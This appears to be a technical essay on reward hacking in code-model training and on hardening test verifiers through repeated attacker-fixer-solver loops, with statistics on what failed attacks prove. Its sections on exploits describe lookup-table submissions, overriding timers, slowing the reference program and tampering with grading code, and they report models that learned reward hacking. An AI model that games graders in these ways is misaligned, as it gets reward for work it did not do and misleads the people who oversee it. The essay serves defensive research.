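# Strengthening tests against reward hacking by repeated attack and repair

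## Why passing the tests does not prove a solution correct

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the task asks. It can happen wherever a program does the scoring, which is nearly always the case in software work. People write automated tests, run the submitted code against them, and count the task as solved if every test passes. One defence is to attack the tests on purpose. An attacker, usually another AI model, looks for wrong solutions that pass, a second model changes the tests so that those solutions fail, and the attacker tries again. How much this loop can achieve depends on what a passing test establishes, which is less than one might think.

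### Tests as score and as reward

Many tasks for coding models come from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task includes a snapshot of a project, an issue (a bug report or feature request), and the tests that the project's programmers wrote when they addressed the issue. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch must make the tests that failed before the fix pass, without breaking those that already passed.

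The *verifier* consists of the tests and the code that runs them and automatically determines whether a submission earns reward. The *reference solution* is the known correct answer supplied with the task. In code-repair tasks, it is the programmers' own fix, usually called the *gold patch*.

In an evaluation, the test verdicts are used only to calculate a model's score, which is the share of tasks it solves. In reinforcement learning, they are used to change the model. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt earns 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. GRPO, the training method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, compares each attempt with the others on the same task, so a task has an effect only when some attempts pass and some fail. The model then learns whatever distinguishes the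 passing attempts, which is ideally, but not necessarily, correctness.

There is surprisingly little evidence that a solution that passes the tests is correct. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the makers of task collections run the tests on two programs before admitting a task: the reference fix, which must pass, and the unrepaired code, which must fail. This shows that the reward is attainable, but not that every correct fix would earn it or that only correct fixes would.

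### Why a finite suite accepts too much

Let C be the set of programs that do what the task asks, and A the set that the verifier accepts. For a suite of n tests, each with an input xᵢ and an expected output yᵢ,

A = { p : p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n }.

The task normally determines the correct output for far more than the n inputs in the suite. Changing any correct program's output at one untested input x\*, and nowhere else, produces a wrong program that still passes every test. Adding x\* to the suite catches this program, but the same construction works at any input that remains untested. So A contains wrong programs unless the tests cover every input for which the task determines an output. If there are infinitely many such inputs, no finite suite can exclude every wrong program.

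Inspecting the code instead of running it does not solve the problem in general. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A proof may well be possible for a particular program. The paper also argues that C itself is not sharply defined, because people often cannot state everything they want until they see a counterexample.

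The argument from x\* proves less than it may seem to, because a program that fails on a single obscure input may be one that nobody would ever submit. The practical question is whether a model attempting the task, or a model in training, produces wrong programs that pass. If it does, the test suite's errors will not average out over many attempts as random noise would. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the wrong acceptances of test suites as persistent, meaning that the same wrong programs pass every time they are submitted. A model that has found such a program is rewarded each time it submits it.

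### False accepts and false rejects

A *false accept* is a wrong solution that passes, and so a member of A but not of C. A *false reject* is a correct solution that fails, a member of C but not of A. (Much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives.) A toy task shows both. Suppose the instruction reads: "`median(xs)` returns the median of a list of numbers and raises a `ValueError` if the list is empty." Here is a false accept:

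```python
def median(xs):
    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]

# the tests
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

Both tests pass, but the function is wrong for lists of even length. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it returns 3, and the median is 2.5. The next version is correct, and a different test rejects it:

```python
def median(xs):
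    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    s, n = sorted(xs), len(xs)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2

# the test
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="no median for empty data"):
    median([])
```

The function raises the right kind of error, but the test also requires a particular wording that is not in the instruction and that the programmer could not have guessed.

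Real tasks go wrong in much the same ways. In their audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a patch to the data library pandas that passed every original test but ignored an argument it was supposed to use. In a task from the library moto, the issue called for an error when a user removes a permission that does not exist, and the hidden test required one exact error message. The model they were training failed all eight attempts at this task. After they added a sentence to the issue stating the message, it solved the task in seven of eight attempts.

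Another moto task shows how a false reject can affect training. The issue asked for paged results from one function, but the tests also required them from a second function that the issue never named. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what the issue asked and failed only the test of the second function. The only attempt that earned reward went beyond the request. The task's only learning signal therefore favoured doing something other than what the user wanted.

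An *exploit* is a submission that earns full reward without doing what the task asks, and a *hackable task* is one whose verifier accepts at least one exploit. Under these definitions an exploit need not be deliberate, although most writers use the word only for submissions found by deliberate search. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes wrong solutions that pass because the tests check too little from those that pass because the agent looked for a way to game the evaluation.

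The argument from x\* shows that nearly every task is hackable if the definition is read strictly. Any published rate of hackable tasks therefore depends on the attacker used. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 22.4% of 49 tasks were hackable with one model as the attacker, and 57.8% of the same tasks with a stronger model.

The studies differ in how they decide that a passing submission is wrong. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, call a verifier hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction. In their audit of existing benchmarks, they had a language model make that judgement and checked a sample by hand. Rajan runs the submission beside the gold patch and counts it as an exploit if the two behave differently. This is more objective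 but measures something slightly different, because the gold patch is only one member of C and a correct submission can behave differently from it. When Rajan applied the comparison to patches from a training set, a review found that many of the differences were harmless variations in ordering or formatting, and that in 15 cases the submitted patch followed the written issue more closely than the gold patch did.

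### Thin checks and exposed grading

Some verifiers fail because they check too little. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists several from tasks that agents carry out on the command line. One looked for a required line in a configuration file but accepted the line inside a comment, where it has no effect. Another was meant to test a script that diagnoses failing disks, but it passed a script that ignored the diagnostic data and relied on the file names. The solution is more and better tests, which could check what the configured service does or rename the files.

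Tests can distinguish right solutions from wrong ones only when the two leave different traces, and sometimes they don't. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container (the sealed software environment where the task runs), overwriting a file and then deleting it leaves the same observable state as only deleting it, so no test run there can distinguish the two.

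Other verifiers fail because the submission can interfere with the grading. The standard example comes from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and rewards them for being correct and fast. Its verifier measured speed with an ordinary timing function that the submitted code could access. As Zhong and colleagues explain, a submission could replace that function with one that always gave the same reading, which would make an unimproved kernel appear infinitely fast.

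Adding test inputs does not help if a submission can change how the verifier measures success, because each new test is as vulnerable as the others. The grading has to run where the submitted code cannot modify it, for example in a separate process. Zeng and colleagues go further and copy only the agent's expected output files into a fresh sandbox, a closed-off environment that holds the verifier.

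Isolation has to be combined with better checks. It does not make weak checks more thorough, and it is easy to get partly wrong because some of the agent's work must still enter the container where the tests run. In one task, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, the first version of the isolation copied the agent's whole working directory into the new container. That directory included test files, so the submission could still replace the real tests with its own. A later repair let through only the file that the task required the agent to change. But testing the submitted code still meant running it, and in the next attack the code tampered, as it ran, with a comparison function that the checks relied on.

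Neither remedy stops an agent from copying the answer. *The Verification Horizon* stresses that tests grade the final state of the code, not how the agent produced it. If an agent copies the original fix from the internet or the project's later history, its patch can be correct, and a test that rejected it would be rejecting correct work. The remedy is to remove the source. The Qwen Team strips the later history from its tasks and cuts off network access where the work doesn't need it.

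### Two ways for a repair to overfit

*Hardening* means changing a verifier so that it rejects exploits it used to accept. The repair is based on a few known exploits and at least one known correct solution, and it can fit either too closely.

A repair overfits to known attacks when it blocks the exploits already seen but leaves others of the same kind open. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks for a working virtual display at three screen resolutions. Their attackers passed it in three independent ways, using counterfeit software packages, a dummy process, and a stand-in program that printed the expected text. Checking that the program is genuine blocks the stand-in but not the other two exploits. Replaying only the old attack would not reveal the remaining gaps, so checking whether the repair is complete requires *held-out attacks*, which were not used to build it.

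Overfitting to the reference solution causes the opposite error. The repaired verifier accepts the reference and similar solutions but rejects valid alternatives, an effect Zhong and colleagues call "solution narrowing". On KernelBench, they kept a repair if the reference solution still passed. Some repairs blocked a standard way of submitting custom kernels that the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never used it, so the check did not detect the problem. On another benchmark, a repair to a task about debugging a statistical model compared the submission's gradients with those of a reference. This blocked submissions that faked a successful run, but it also rejected legitimate attempts that had changed the model's objective, for instance by adding a penalty on large coefficients.

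Running each new test on the reference solution is still worthwhile, because 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan failed on it. But a test that passes this check can still reject other correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues report a proposed repair that passed a replay of 11 stored solutions but then rejected a new, legitimate one that needed a file the repair had excluded. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that exposed wrong programs but also required correct ones to handle inputs outside the specification.

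### Why it matters for training

Bad tests in a benchmark mislead its readers, but in a training environment they change the model. Three accounts describe models that learned to hack, but they disagree on how far the bad behaviour spread. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in the company's production coding environments became misaligned more broadly, behaving badly on unrelated matters. The model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* generalised very little beyond seeking reward where it was easy to get. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which a deliberately mistrained model cheated on graded tasks.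 Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless a prompt presented a harmful request as something to be graded.

A verifier can eliminate false accepts by rejecting everything, or false rejects by accepting everything, so a drop in successful attacks means little unless we also know whether more honest solutions are being rejected. We also need to know which model made the attacks, because a test suite that defeats the model used to repair it may fail against a stronger model or one that can read the verifier's code. The evidence therefore needs to show whether repeated attack and repair lowers false accepts without raising false rejects, and against which attackers.

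## The attack-and-repair loop, step by step

Zhong and colleagues published the first version of the loop in June 2026. In October, Zeng and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, published a version that runs more checks on each repair. Besides the attacker, which both papers call the hacker, both versions have a *fixer*, which changes the verifier, and a *solver*, which attempts the task honestly. One language model can play all three roles because each has its own container and instructions.

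### The algorithm

1. Check that the task is solvable. A solver attempts the task before the first repair, and if it never passes, the task leaves the loop. Zhong and colleagues allow four attempts. Without this step, a solver's failure later on could mean that a repair is too strict or that the task was too hard all along.
2. Attack. The attacker receives the task's instruction, along with the goal of earning the reward without doing the work. It has three attempts per round. After a failure, the next attempt starts with a summary of what the attacker tried and what the verifier printed.
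3. Judge the success. If an attempt earns the reward, a model decides whether it was an exploit or an honest solution. Only exploits call for a repair.
4. Repair. The fixer receives an account of the exploit and edits a copy of the verifier. It may also edit the environment in which the task runs. It may not touch the instruction or the reference solution, so it cannot get rid of an exploit by changing what the task asks.
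5. Validate. The edited copy goes through one or more *validation gates*, checks that a repair must pass before the loop keeps it.
6. Commit or return. A repair that passes becomes the current version of the verifier. Otherwise the loop discards it, and the fixer tries again on the same exploit, this time with a record of what went wrong.
7. Attack again. The loop goes back to step 2 with the new version.
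8. Stop. The loop ends when all three attempts in a round fail, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds (10 in the June experiments, 15 in October).

An attacker sometimes earns the reward by simply doing the task, although its instructions forbid this. If the loop treated that as an exploit, the fixer would start blocking correct work. In the June version, the fixer itself leaves a marker file when it considers a solution honest. After three such markers in a row, the loop ends and the task counts as robust. Zeng and colleagues give the decision to a separate judge model, which reads the instruction, the reward, a summary of the attack and the end of the verifier's log. They tell it to trust the log over the attacker's own account. The judge can also mistake an exploit for an honest solution, in which case the fixer never receives the exploit and the hole stays open.

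For most tasks, the target reward in step 2 is an ordinary pass. KernelBench scores kernels by measured speed, so the loop needs a cut-off. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack only if the verifier reported at least a tenfold speed-up, while an honest kernel needed to run only half as fast as the reference. This wide gap keeps the loop from counting a fast, honest kernel as an attack.

The loop returns to step 2 because a repair often changes the next exploit. One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks asked for a program that shuts down its worker processes in an orderly way and kills any that don't exit. The original verifier read the workers' log, and the attacker forged the log entries. The fixer then made the verifier check the processes directly. In its next submission, the attacker replaced the worker that ignored shutdown requests with one that exited on request. The verifier needed four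 repairs before three attacks in a row failed. A single round would have missed the later exploits, because attackers had no reason to try them while forging the log still worked.

Zeng and colleagues let the loop stop early only if it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attempt against the current version of the verifier has earned the target reward. Without the second condition, three attempts that failed by chance could end the loop even though an earlier one had succeeded against the same verifier. Even with both conditions, an early stop shows only that one attacker failed within one budget, and what that implies is a theoretical question.

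### What each role sees

Each role gets only the information its job requires. The table follows the October version.

| Role | What it sees | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The instruction, the attack goal, the verifier's code, this round's failed attempts | Its own submission |
| Judge | The instruction, the reward, a summary of the attack, the end of the verifier's log | Nothing |
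| Fixer | The instruction, the exploit, the verifier and environment, the reference solution, some other correct solutions, reasons for earlier refusals | The verifier and environment |
| Patch reviewer | The instruction, the verifier before and after the repair | Nothing |
| Solver, when validating a repair | The instruction only | Its own submission |

The solver's row is the shortest because a solver that could read the repaired verifier could satisfy requirements that the instruction never mentions. Its success would then hide that the repair had added those requirements.

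If the loop had only an attacker and a fixer, the fixer would succeed whenever the attacker found no further exploit. It could do this by making the verifier reject everything.

A fixer can drift towards that result without intending to cheat. Banning a feature that the exploit used is usually easier than checking the behaviour that the exploit faked, but each ban also rejects some correct programs. The solver's failures provide the missing evidence that a repair has gone too far. Zhong and colleagues saw this drift on KernelBench, where they had replaced the solver with the reference solution to save money. Several saved versions of the verifier blocked every attack and every honest attempt in their evaluation.

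One honest success shows only that the verifier still accepts some correct program. A repair could make the verifier reject nearly all other correct programs and still pass this check.

### The validation gates

The gate that needs the least compute runs the reference solution through the repaired verifier. It catches repairs that are simply broken, such as a new test that has the wrong expected answer or looks for a file that does not exist. It needs almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it tests only one program, which the fixer has usually read.

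Zeng and colleagues also checked each repair against stored correct solutions. They collected these from earlier runs of weaker models and turned each into a script that repeats the recorded session. They kept a solution only after confirming that it still passed and was not a reward hack. A repaired test must accept every stored solution. This requirement catches repairs that fit the reference solution too closely, as well as later repairs that reject an approach earlier versions accepted.

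The fixer also sees some of the stored solutions, so it could write a check that accepts those and little else. Its instructions include a warning against this and a recommendation to test behaviour instead of matching the code's text. The fixer may not heed the warning, so the fresh solver provides a further check. It works from the original instruction without access to the verifier or the reference, and its solution may be unlike any that the fixer expected or the store contains. It catches repairs that reject an unfamiliar but correct approach, and repairs that require something the instruction leaves out.

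The repair refused in the previous section, even though all 11 stored solutions passed, shows how this gate works. The task was to write a command-line image classifier. The attacker had looked up answers by file name, so the fixer added checks on the images' contents and limited which files reached the verifier. A fresh solver then wrote a small launcher that called a second program file. The verifier no longer received that second file, so the solution failed with a missing-file error. Given that error, the fixer let the file through and kept the new image checks. On the second try, the stored solutions and another fresh solver's solution all passed.

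A fresh solver can also fail through its own mistakes, in which case the gate rejects a sound repair. After such a failure, Zeng and colleagues run a diagnostic solver that, unlike the fresh solver, may read the repaired verifier but is told to solve the task honestly. If it succeeds where the fresh solver failed, the repaired verifier may require something that the instruction does not state. The fixer receives the result as advice, but the repair stays rejected.

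All three of these gates run correct solutions, so they can detect only false rejects. A repair that deleted half the tests would pass the gates more easily than a good repair would. To catch such repairs, patch review uses a language model to compare the verifier before and after the change. The model blocks the repair if it removes or weakens a real check without an adequate replacement, hides the tests, or otherwise changes what counts as finishing the task. It may approve a looser check if the old one was rejecting correct work. In the October version, the review comes first, then the replay, and the solver runs only if neither has failed. When a fresh solver's solution passes, the loop adds it to the store, so the replay becomes more demanding as the loop goes on.

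In both papers' pseudocode, no gate runs the old exploit against the repaired verifier. The fixer has instructions to stop the exploit, and the next attack tests whether it did. A useless repair can therefore pass every gate and stay in place until an attacker finds the same exploit again.

### Letting the attacker read the verifier

A *verifier-aware* attacker can read the verifier's code, while a *blind* one sees only the task and its working environment. Zhong and colleagues mainly want to defend against blind attackers, because a model in training or under evaluation does not normally see the tests. They still let the loop's attacker read the verifier's code, because a blind attacker would have to guess what the verifier checks, and the loop can repair only the weaknesses its attacker finds. If a repair removes the underlying weakness, blind attackers can't exploit it either, even if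 it was found by reading the code.

The best example comes from a KernelBench task about average pooling, an operation that replaces blocks of numbers with their means. The verifier divides the reference program's running time by the submission's. An attacker that had read this code saw that it could raise the ratio by slowing down the reference program instead of speeding up its submission. A blind attacker could in principle have thought of this too, but none did in 49 attempts at the task. Attackers that could read the verifier used the idea twice.

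The two teams disagree about how far an attacker should exploit its access to the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues tell their attacker to ignore any exploit it would have almost no chance of finding without the code, such as overwriting one internal variable by name. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker that already knows the defence, and accept any exploit that works a second time. Zeng's rule seems safer for a verifier whose code may become public, though it makes the fixer repair holes that a model without the code would probably never find. Zhong and colleagues also recommend removing access to the code after the eighth of ten rounds, so that the last two rounds test the verifier against the kind of attacker expected in use.

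The attacker's access to the verifier has a large effect. In the October experiments, verifiers produced by a loop whose attacker couldn't read them were exploited much more often by a stronger attacker that could.

### Sharing repairs across tasks

The 100 KernelBench tasks in the June experiment use the same grading code, so an exploit of its timer works on every task. If each task had its own isolated loop, 100 fixers would each have to invent the same repair.

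Zhong and colleagues keep a shared repository for such cases. When a repair would help other tasks, the fixer removes anything specific to its own task and adds the repair there. When the loop for another task finds a new entry, it skips the attack for one round while its fixer merges the repair. A loop may not skip two attacks in a row, because it could then keep importing repairs from other tasks and never run an attack that might uncover its own task's weaknesses.

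Sharing repairs across tasks also spreads mistakes. On KernelBench, one fixer wrote a custom kernel to test a set of imported repairs and found that the repairs rejected it. The fixer narrowed them, and honest solutions passed again. In the next two rounds, it imported the broad version again from tasks whose fixers had not run that test, which undid the correction.

Zeng and colleagues have their KernelBench fixers share notes. Each note describes the exploit, the repair, what the repair assumes, and any honest behaviour it forbids. The loop records whether the gates accepted the repair, and keeps notes on rejected repairs so that other fixers can avoid the same mistakes. Attackers read the notes too, and can check whether a defence that protects one task is missing from another. A fixer may copy repairs to the common grading code but must write the task-specific parts itself, and every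 borrowed repair still has to pass the gates. Using a note takes the fixer more work than applying a ready-made patch, but the note at least includes a warning about side effects.

Neither arrangement helps much when tasks are graded in unrelated ways. For example, a repair to a kernel timer does not help with a task about log files.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

In the June version, the tests run in the same container as the agent and, by default, with the same permissions. The fixer therefore has to protect them from anything the agent may have left behind, such as altered system programs or a running background process.

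Zeng and colleagues grade in a fresh sandbox, which removes most of this problem before the first attack. A script chooses which files to transfer to the sandbox. It runs the reference solution in a disposable container, lists the files that change, adds those the tests mention, and leaves out temporary ones. The list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. The solvability check runs after this step, so it also shows whether moving to a new sandbox has broken the task.

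Separation is harder when the verifier has to run the agent's code. On KernelBench, the verifier must run the submitted kernel to measure its speed, which brings untrusted code into the clean sandbox. Zeng and colleagues therefore time the kernel from outside the process that runs it.

The fixer may also change the list of files, because the list is itself a defence. If the list is too long, altered tests or programs can get into the sandbox, as happened in the Astropy task. If it is too short, part of an honest solution is left out and the solution scores zero, as in the image-classifier task. The right length depends on how people might reasonably solve the task, which can't be learned from one run of the reference solution. Changes to the list pass through the same gates as changes to the tests. When Zeng and colleagues froze the list at its first version, the finished verifiers were noticeably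 easier to exploit.

### A worked example

Here is an invented task small enough to follow through several rounds. The instruction reads: "`distinct(xs)` returns the distinct elements of a list of integers in ascending order." The reference solution returns `sorted(set(xs))`, and the verifier starts with two example tests:

```python
assert distinct([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3]
assert distinct([2, 2]) == [2]
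```

A solver passes, so the task enters the loop. In the first round the attacker reads the tests and submits a lookup table:

```python
def distinct(xs):
    table = {(3, 1, 3): [1, 3], (2, 2): [2]}
    return table[tuple(xs)]
```

This passes both tests and crashes on any other list. The judge labels it an exploit, and the fixer adds a third example, `[5, 4, 4]`. The reference, the stored solutions and a fresh solver all pass the new test, and the reviewer has no reason to object. The loop commits the repair, which does no harm but barely strengthens the tests.

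In the second round the attacker adds one row to its table. It could go on like this forever, since a table with n rows passes any n fixed examples. This time the fixer makes up new lists whenever the verifier runs and compares the answers with the reference:

```python
rng = random.SystemRandom()
for _ in range(100):
    xs = [rng.randint(1, 50) for _ in range(20)]
    assert distinct(list(xs)) == reference(xs)
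```

There are 50²⁰ such lists, or about 10³⁴, and a table with a billion rows would cover roughly one in 10²⁵ of them. The repair therefore blocks lookup tables in general, including those no attacker has tried. But the lists must be unpredictable. If the verifier used the same random seed every time, an attacker that had read the code could generate the 100 lists in advance and put them in its table. A program that fails only on negative numbers would still pass, because the fixer drew the numbers from 1 to 50.

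Much the same thing happened in a KernelBench task about computing means. The verifier checked the output of every timed run but used the same input each time, so the attacker's kernel computed the answer once and then returned the saved copy. The repair supplied a new input for each run. Each input took up about 8 gigabytes, so the verifier had to create and release them one at a time.

Back in the toy task, the verifier now contains a copy of the reference, and the submission runs in the same process. In the third round the attacker submits a function that imports the verifier's reference and returns whatever it returns. This gives the right answer during grading and fails anywhere else. The fixer reacts with a quick ban on `import` statements. The reference has none, so it passes, as do the stored solutions, which happen to use only loops and sets. The reviewer sees no weakened check and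 approves. Then a fresh solver writes this:

```python
from itertools import groupby

def distinct(xs):
    return [x for x, _ in groupby(sorted(xs))]
```

The function is correct, and the instruction doesn't forbid imports. But the function fails the repaired verifier, so the loop rejects the repair and returns the failed solution to the fixer. The fixer now runs the submission in a separate process that has no copy of the reference, sends it the lists, and compares the answers outside that process. This stops the exploit and lets legitimate programs use imports again.

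If the reference solution had been its only check, the loop would have kept the ban, just as the June run on KernelBench kept its block on custom kernels. In that run, the fixers had disabled a part of Python to stop submissions from inspecting the verifier, but the usual way of compiling a custom kernel depends on that part.

### Red and blue teams without a solver

Security researchers run similar rounds of attack and repair on ordinary software. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a "red team" of AI agents attack a system and a "blue team" repair it. They tried this on a pharmacy-management website with ten selected vulnerabilities, where the blue team patched the code, and on a filter meant to stop harmful requests to a language model, where the blue team added rules.

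Neither system is a grader, and neither experiment has a solver. After a patch to the website, regression tests (tests that existing functions still work) check that the service is running. For the filter, the team generated three harmless requests for each harmful one and checked that the filter let them through. These checks resemble running the reference solution and replaying stored solutions. They suit a website better than a verifier because the website's proper behaviour exists before the repair and can be tested directly. A verifier has to accept correct programs that nobody has written yet, and a solver is needed to produce some of them.

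The website loop also has different stopping rules. It runs for at most five rounds and stops earlier if the teams report nothing new, the patching step fails, or the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds. An unchanged number is a weak reason to stop, because vulnerabilities can remain.

Huang and colleagues credit the blue team with a defence only if the attack fails and the website still works. They separately count cases in which the attack fails because the patch has broken the site. Such breakage reached 60% in a comparison system without the adversarial rounds, but stayed at zero with the red team's reports. The researchers attribute this to the precision of the reports, since a blue team that knows exactly where the fault is doesn't need to make sweeping changes.

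That result is weak evidence for doing without a solver, because the experiment covered one website and its regression tests checked for crude failures such as server errors and missing pages. The KernelBench fixers also had detailed accounts of each exploit, but they still blocked the standard way of solving the task.

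## Theory: when the loop stops and what stopping proves

The loop usually ends when its attacker fails three times in a row. This doesn't prove the verifier sound, because no attacker is certain to find an exploit whenever one exists. What we can conclude depends on how repairs change the set of accepted programs and on how likely the attacks were to succeed.

### Adding tests and rewriting the verifier

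As before, C is the set of programs that do what the task asks. Let Aₜ be the set that the verifier accepts after t repairs, and suppose that the fixer may only add tests. A submission must pass every test, so if T is the set of programs that pass the new one,

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ ∩ T,

and therefore A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … . The accepted set can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow. An exploit that has left it can never return. Unfortunately, neither can a correct program. The set of false accepts can only shrink and the set of false rejects can only grow, so a loop that only adds tests can never correct a test that demands one exact error message, or undo a bad repair of its own.

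The argument assumes that adding a test doesn't change the old tests' verdicts. This assumption can fail even if the fixer deletes nothing. In the list example, the random test added a copy of the reference solution to the verifier, and the next exploit called that copy. The same submission would have crashed under the earlier version, which had no copy to call, so adding the test enlarged the set of accepted submissions.

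Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both let the fixer rewrite the verifier, so neither guarantee holds for their methods. Rewriting is useful because the new verifier can accept a correct program that the old one rejected, but it can also accept an old exploit again. If every new version had to reject an archive of known exploits and accept an archive of known correct solutions, both guarantees would hold again, but only for the archived programs. Zeng and colleagues keep only the archive of correct solutions.

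The set can shrink every round without getting close to C, as the ever longer lookup tables in the list example show. The loop makes real progress only when a repair removes a whole family of exploits. If all the exploits rest on k weaknesses, and each repair removes one weakness completely without creating another, at most k attacks can succeed.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The closest formal analogue of the loop is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a method for building programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that is right on all the examples collected so far. A checker, called the oracle, looks for an input on which the program is wrong. If the oracle finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the examples and proposes another program.

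If there are only K candidate programs and one of them is correct, the process ends after at most K − 1 counterexamples. Each counterexample rules out at least the program it refutes, and the learner never proposes that program again.

The process may still be very slow. Jha and Seshia (2015) prove in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that, for a finite class of programs, the number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension. This is the number of examples a teacher must reveal to single out any program in the class. If a class contains a correct program and every program that differs from it at exactly one input, singling out the correct program requires an example at every input. For a function of two 32-bit numbers, that is 2⁶⁴ examples, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

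In hardening, the fixer is the learner, and it learns the verifier. Jha and Seshia define a concept as a set of examples, which fits well if the examples are programs and the concept is the accepted set A. The attacker supplies programs that A wrongly includes, and the solver and the stored solutions supply programs that belong in A.

The termination guarantee doesn't apply here, because the fixer can write infinitely many different verifiers. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) states that CEGIS may or may not end with the correct program when the candidate space is infinite. At best, the loop converges in the limit, meaning that from some round onwards the learner's proposal is right and never changes. Nobody inside the loop can recognise that round, because a finished verifier looks the same as one whose next exploit hasn't been found yet. Limiting the length of the verifier's code would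 make the space finite but would hardly help, since there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible files of 1,000 bytes.

Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of query by what it means when the oracle finds no counterexample. For a correctness query, the oracle must produce a counterexample whenever one exists, so finding none proves that none exists. For a counterexample query, the oracle produces one if it can, but it may miss one that exists. An attacker answers only the second kind, so three failed attacks don't prove that no attack would succeed.

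Jha and Seshia also assume that the oracle always answers correctly, whereas in hardening the judge model can be wrong about which attacks were exploits. They show that always giving the learner the smallest counterexample doesn't enlarge the range of programs it can eventually find. By analogy, asking the attacker for its simplest exploit might save some rounds, but it probably wouldn't let the loop find a verifier it couldn't otherwise reach.

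### What n failed attacks show

A failed attack is not a proof, but it is still evidence, and we can work out how much. Suppose each attack on a finished verifier succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any value of p that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the upper bound

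p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attacks, n | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

For n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

After three failures, the same attacker might still succeed in more than half of its attempts. Zeng and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before hardening, and that 201 of them withstood all three of its attempts afterwards. For any one of the 201, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 63%. Pooling their 603 failed attacks to claim a bound of 0.5% would be a mistake, because the group includes only tasks on which every attack failed. A task that the attacker beats 20% of the time still has a 51% chance of surviving three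 attempts (0.8³). The success rate over all 295 tasks is a fair estimate of the average, but it doesn't show which tasks are safe.

The attempts within the loop are not independent either, because the second and third start with an account of the earlier failures. This may help the attacker or keep it working on a hopeless idea, in which case three failures provide little more evidence than one.

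The stopping rule creates a less obvious problem. The bound holds for a fixed number of attacks on a fixed verifier, whereas the loop attacks in every round and stops at the first round with three failures. If the repairs achieve nothing and each attack succeeds with probability 63%, each round has a 5% chance of three failures. The chance that this happens at least once in the 10 rounds of the June version is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If each attack succeeds with probability 30%, the chance is over 98%, so a loop with useless repairs would almost always end with the task declared robust. The three failures that end the loop therefore shouldn't also serve as its evaluation. Both teams avoid this by running fresh attacks on the finished verifiers.

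The bound applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. In the average-pooling task, 49 blind attacks missed the exploit, which puts the blind attacker's rate of finding it below about 6%, but attackers that could read the verifier found it.

Even a very low exploit rate can matter in training. Suppose a model exploits a task in 0.1% of its attempts, a rate that 299 failed attacks could not rule out. Over 10,000 attempts, it would receive about 10 undeserved rewards, and each would make the exploit more likely the next time.

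### What random tests catch

Nearly the same calculation shows how many random tests it takes to catch an exploit. Let q be the share of the generator's inputs on which the exploit gives a wrong answer. A single random test misses it with probability 1 − q, so N independent tests catch it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

An exploit that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests, and a 99% chance with 500. If it is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, 500 tests catch it 39% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

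These figures assume that the attacker wrote the exploit before the verifier drew the inputs. An attacker that knows the inputs in advance can store the answers in its program, but only if they fit. If there are M possible programs that are each wrong on at least a share q of inputs, the chance that any of them passes all N tests is at most the sum of their separate chances, M(1 − q)^N. For programs of up to 1,000 bytes, M is at most about 10²⁴⁰⁸. With q = 0.01, about 552,000 random tests bring the sum below 5%, and a table of that many answers doesn't fit into 1,000 bytes. So with 95% probability, no program of up to 1,000 bytes that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs can pass, even if its author has read every test.

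The result holds only if programs are isolated from the expected answers, because a short program that can read the answers while it runs doesn't have to store them. The result also doesn't cover programs that are wrong on less than 1% of inputs.

More seriously, q depends on the generator. In the list example, q is 0 for a function that fails only on negative numbers, because the generator never produces any. The formula then gives a probability of 0 for every N. Adding a second source of inputs helps. If one test in ten comes from a generator on which the exploit always fails, q rises to 0.1, and 44 tests catch the exploit 99% of the time.

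Someone still has to decide what the second generator should produce, which requires an idea of where programs are likely to go wrong.

### Mutation testing and its two assumptions

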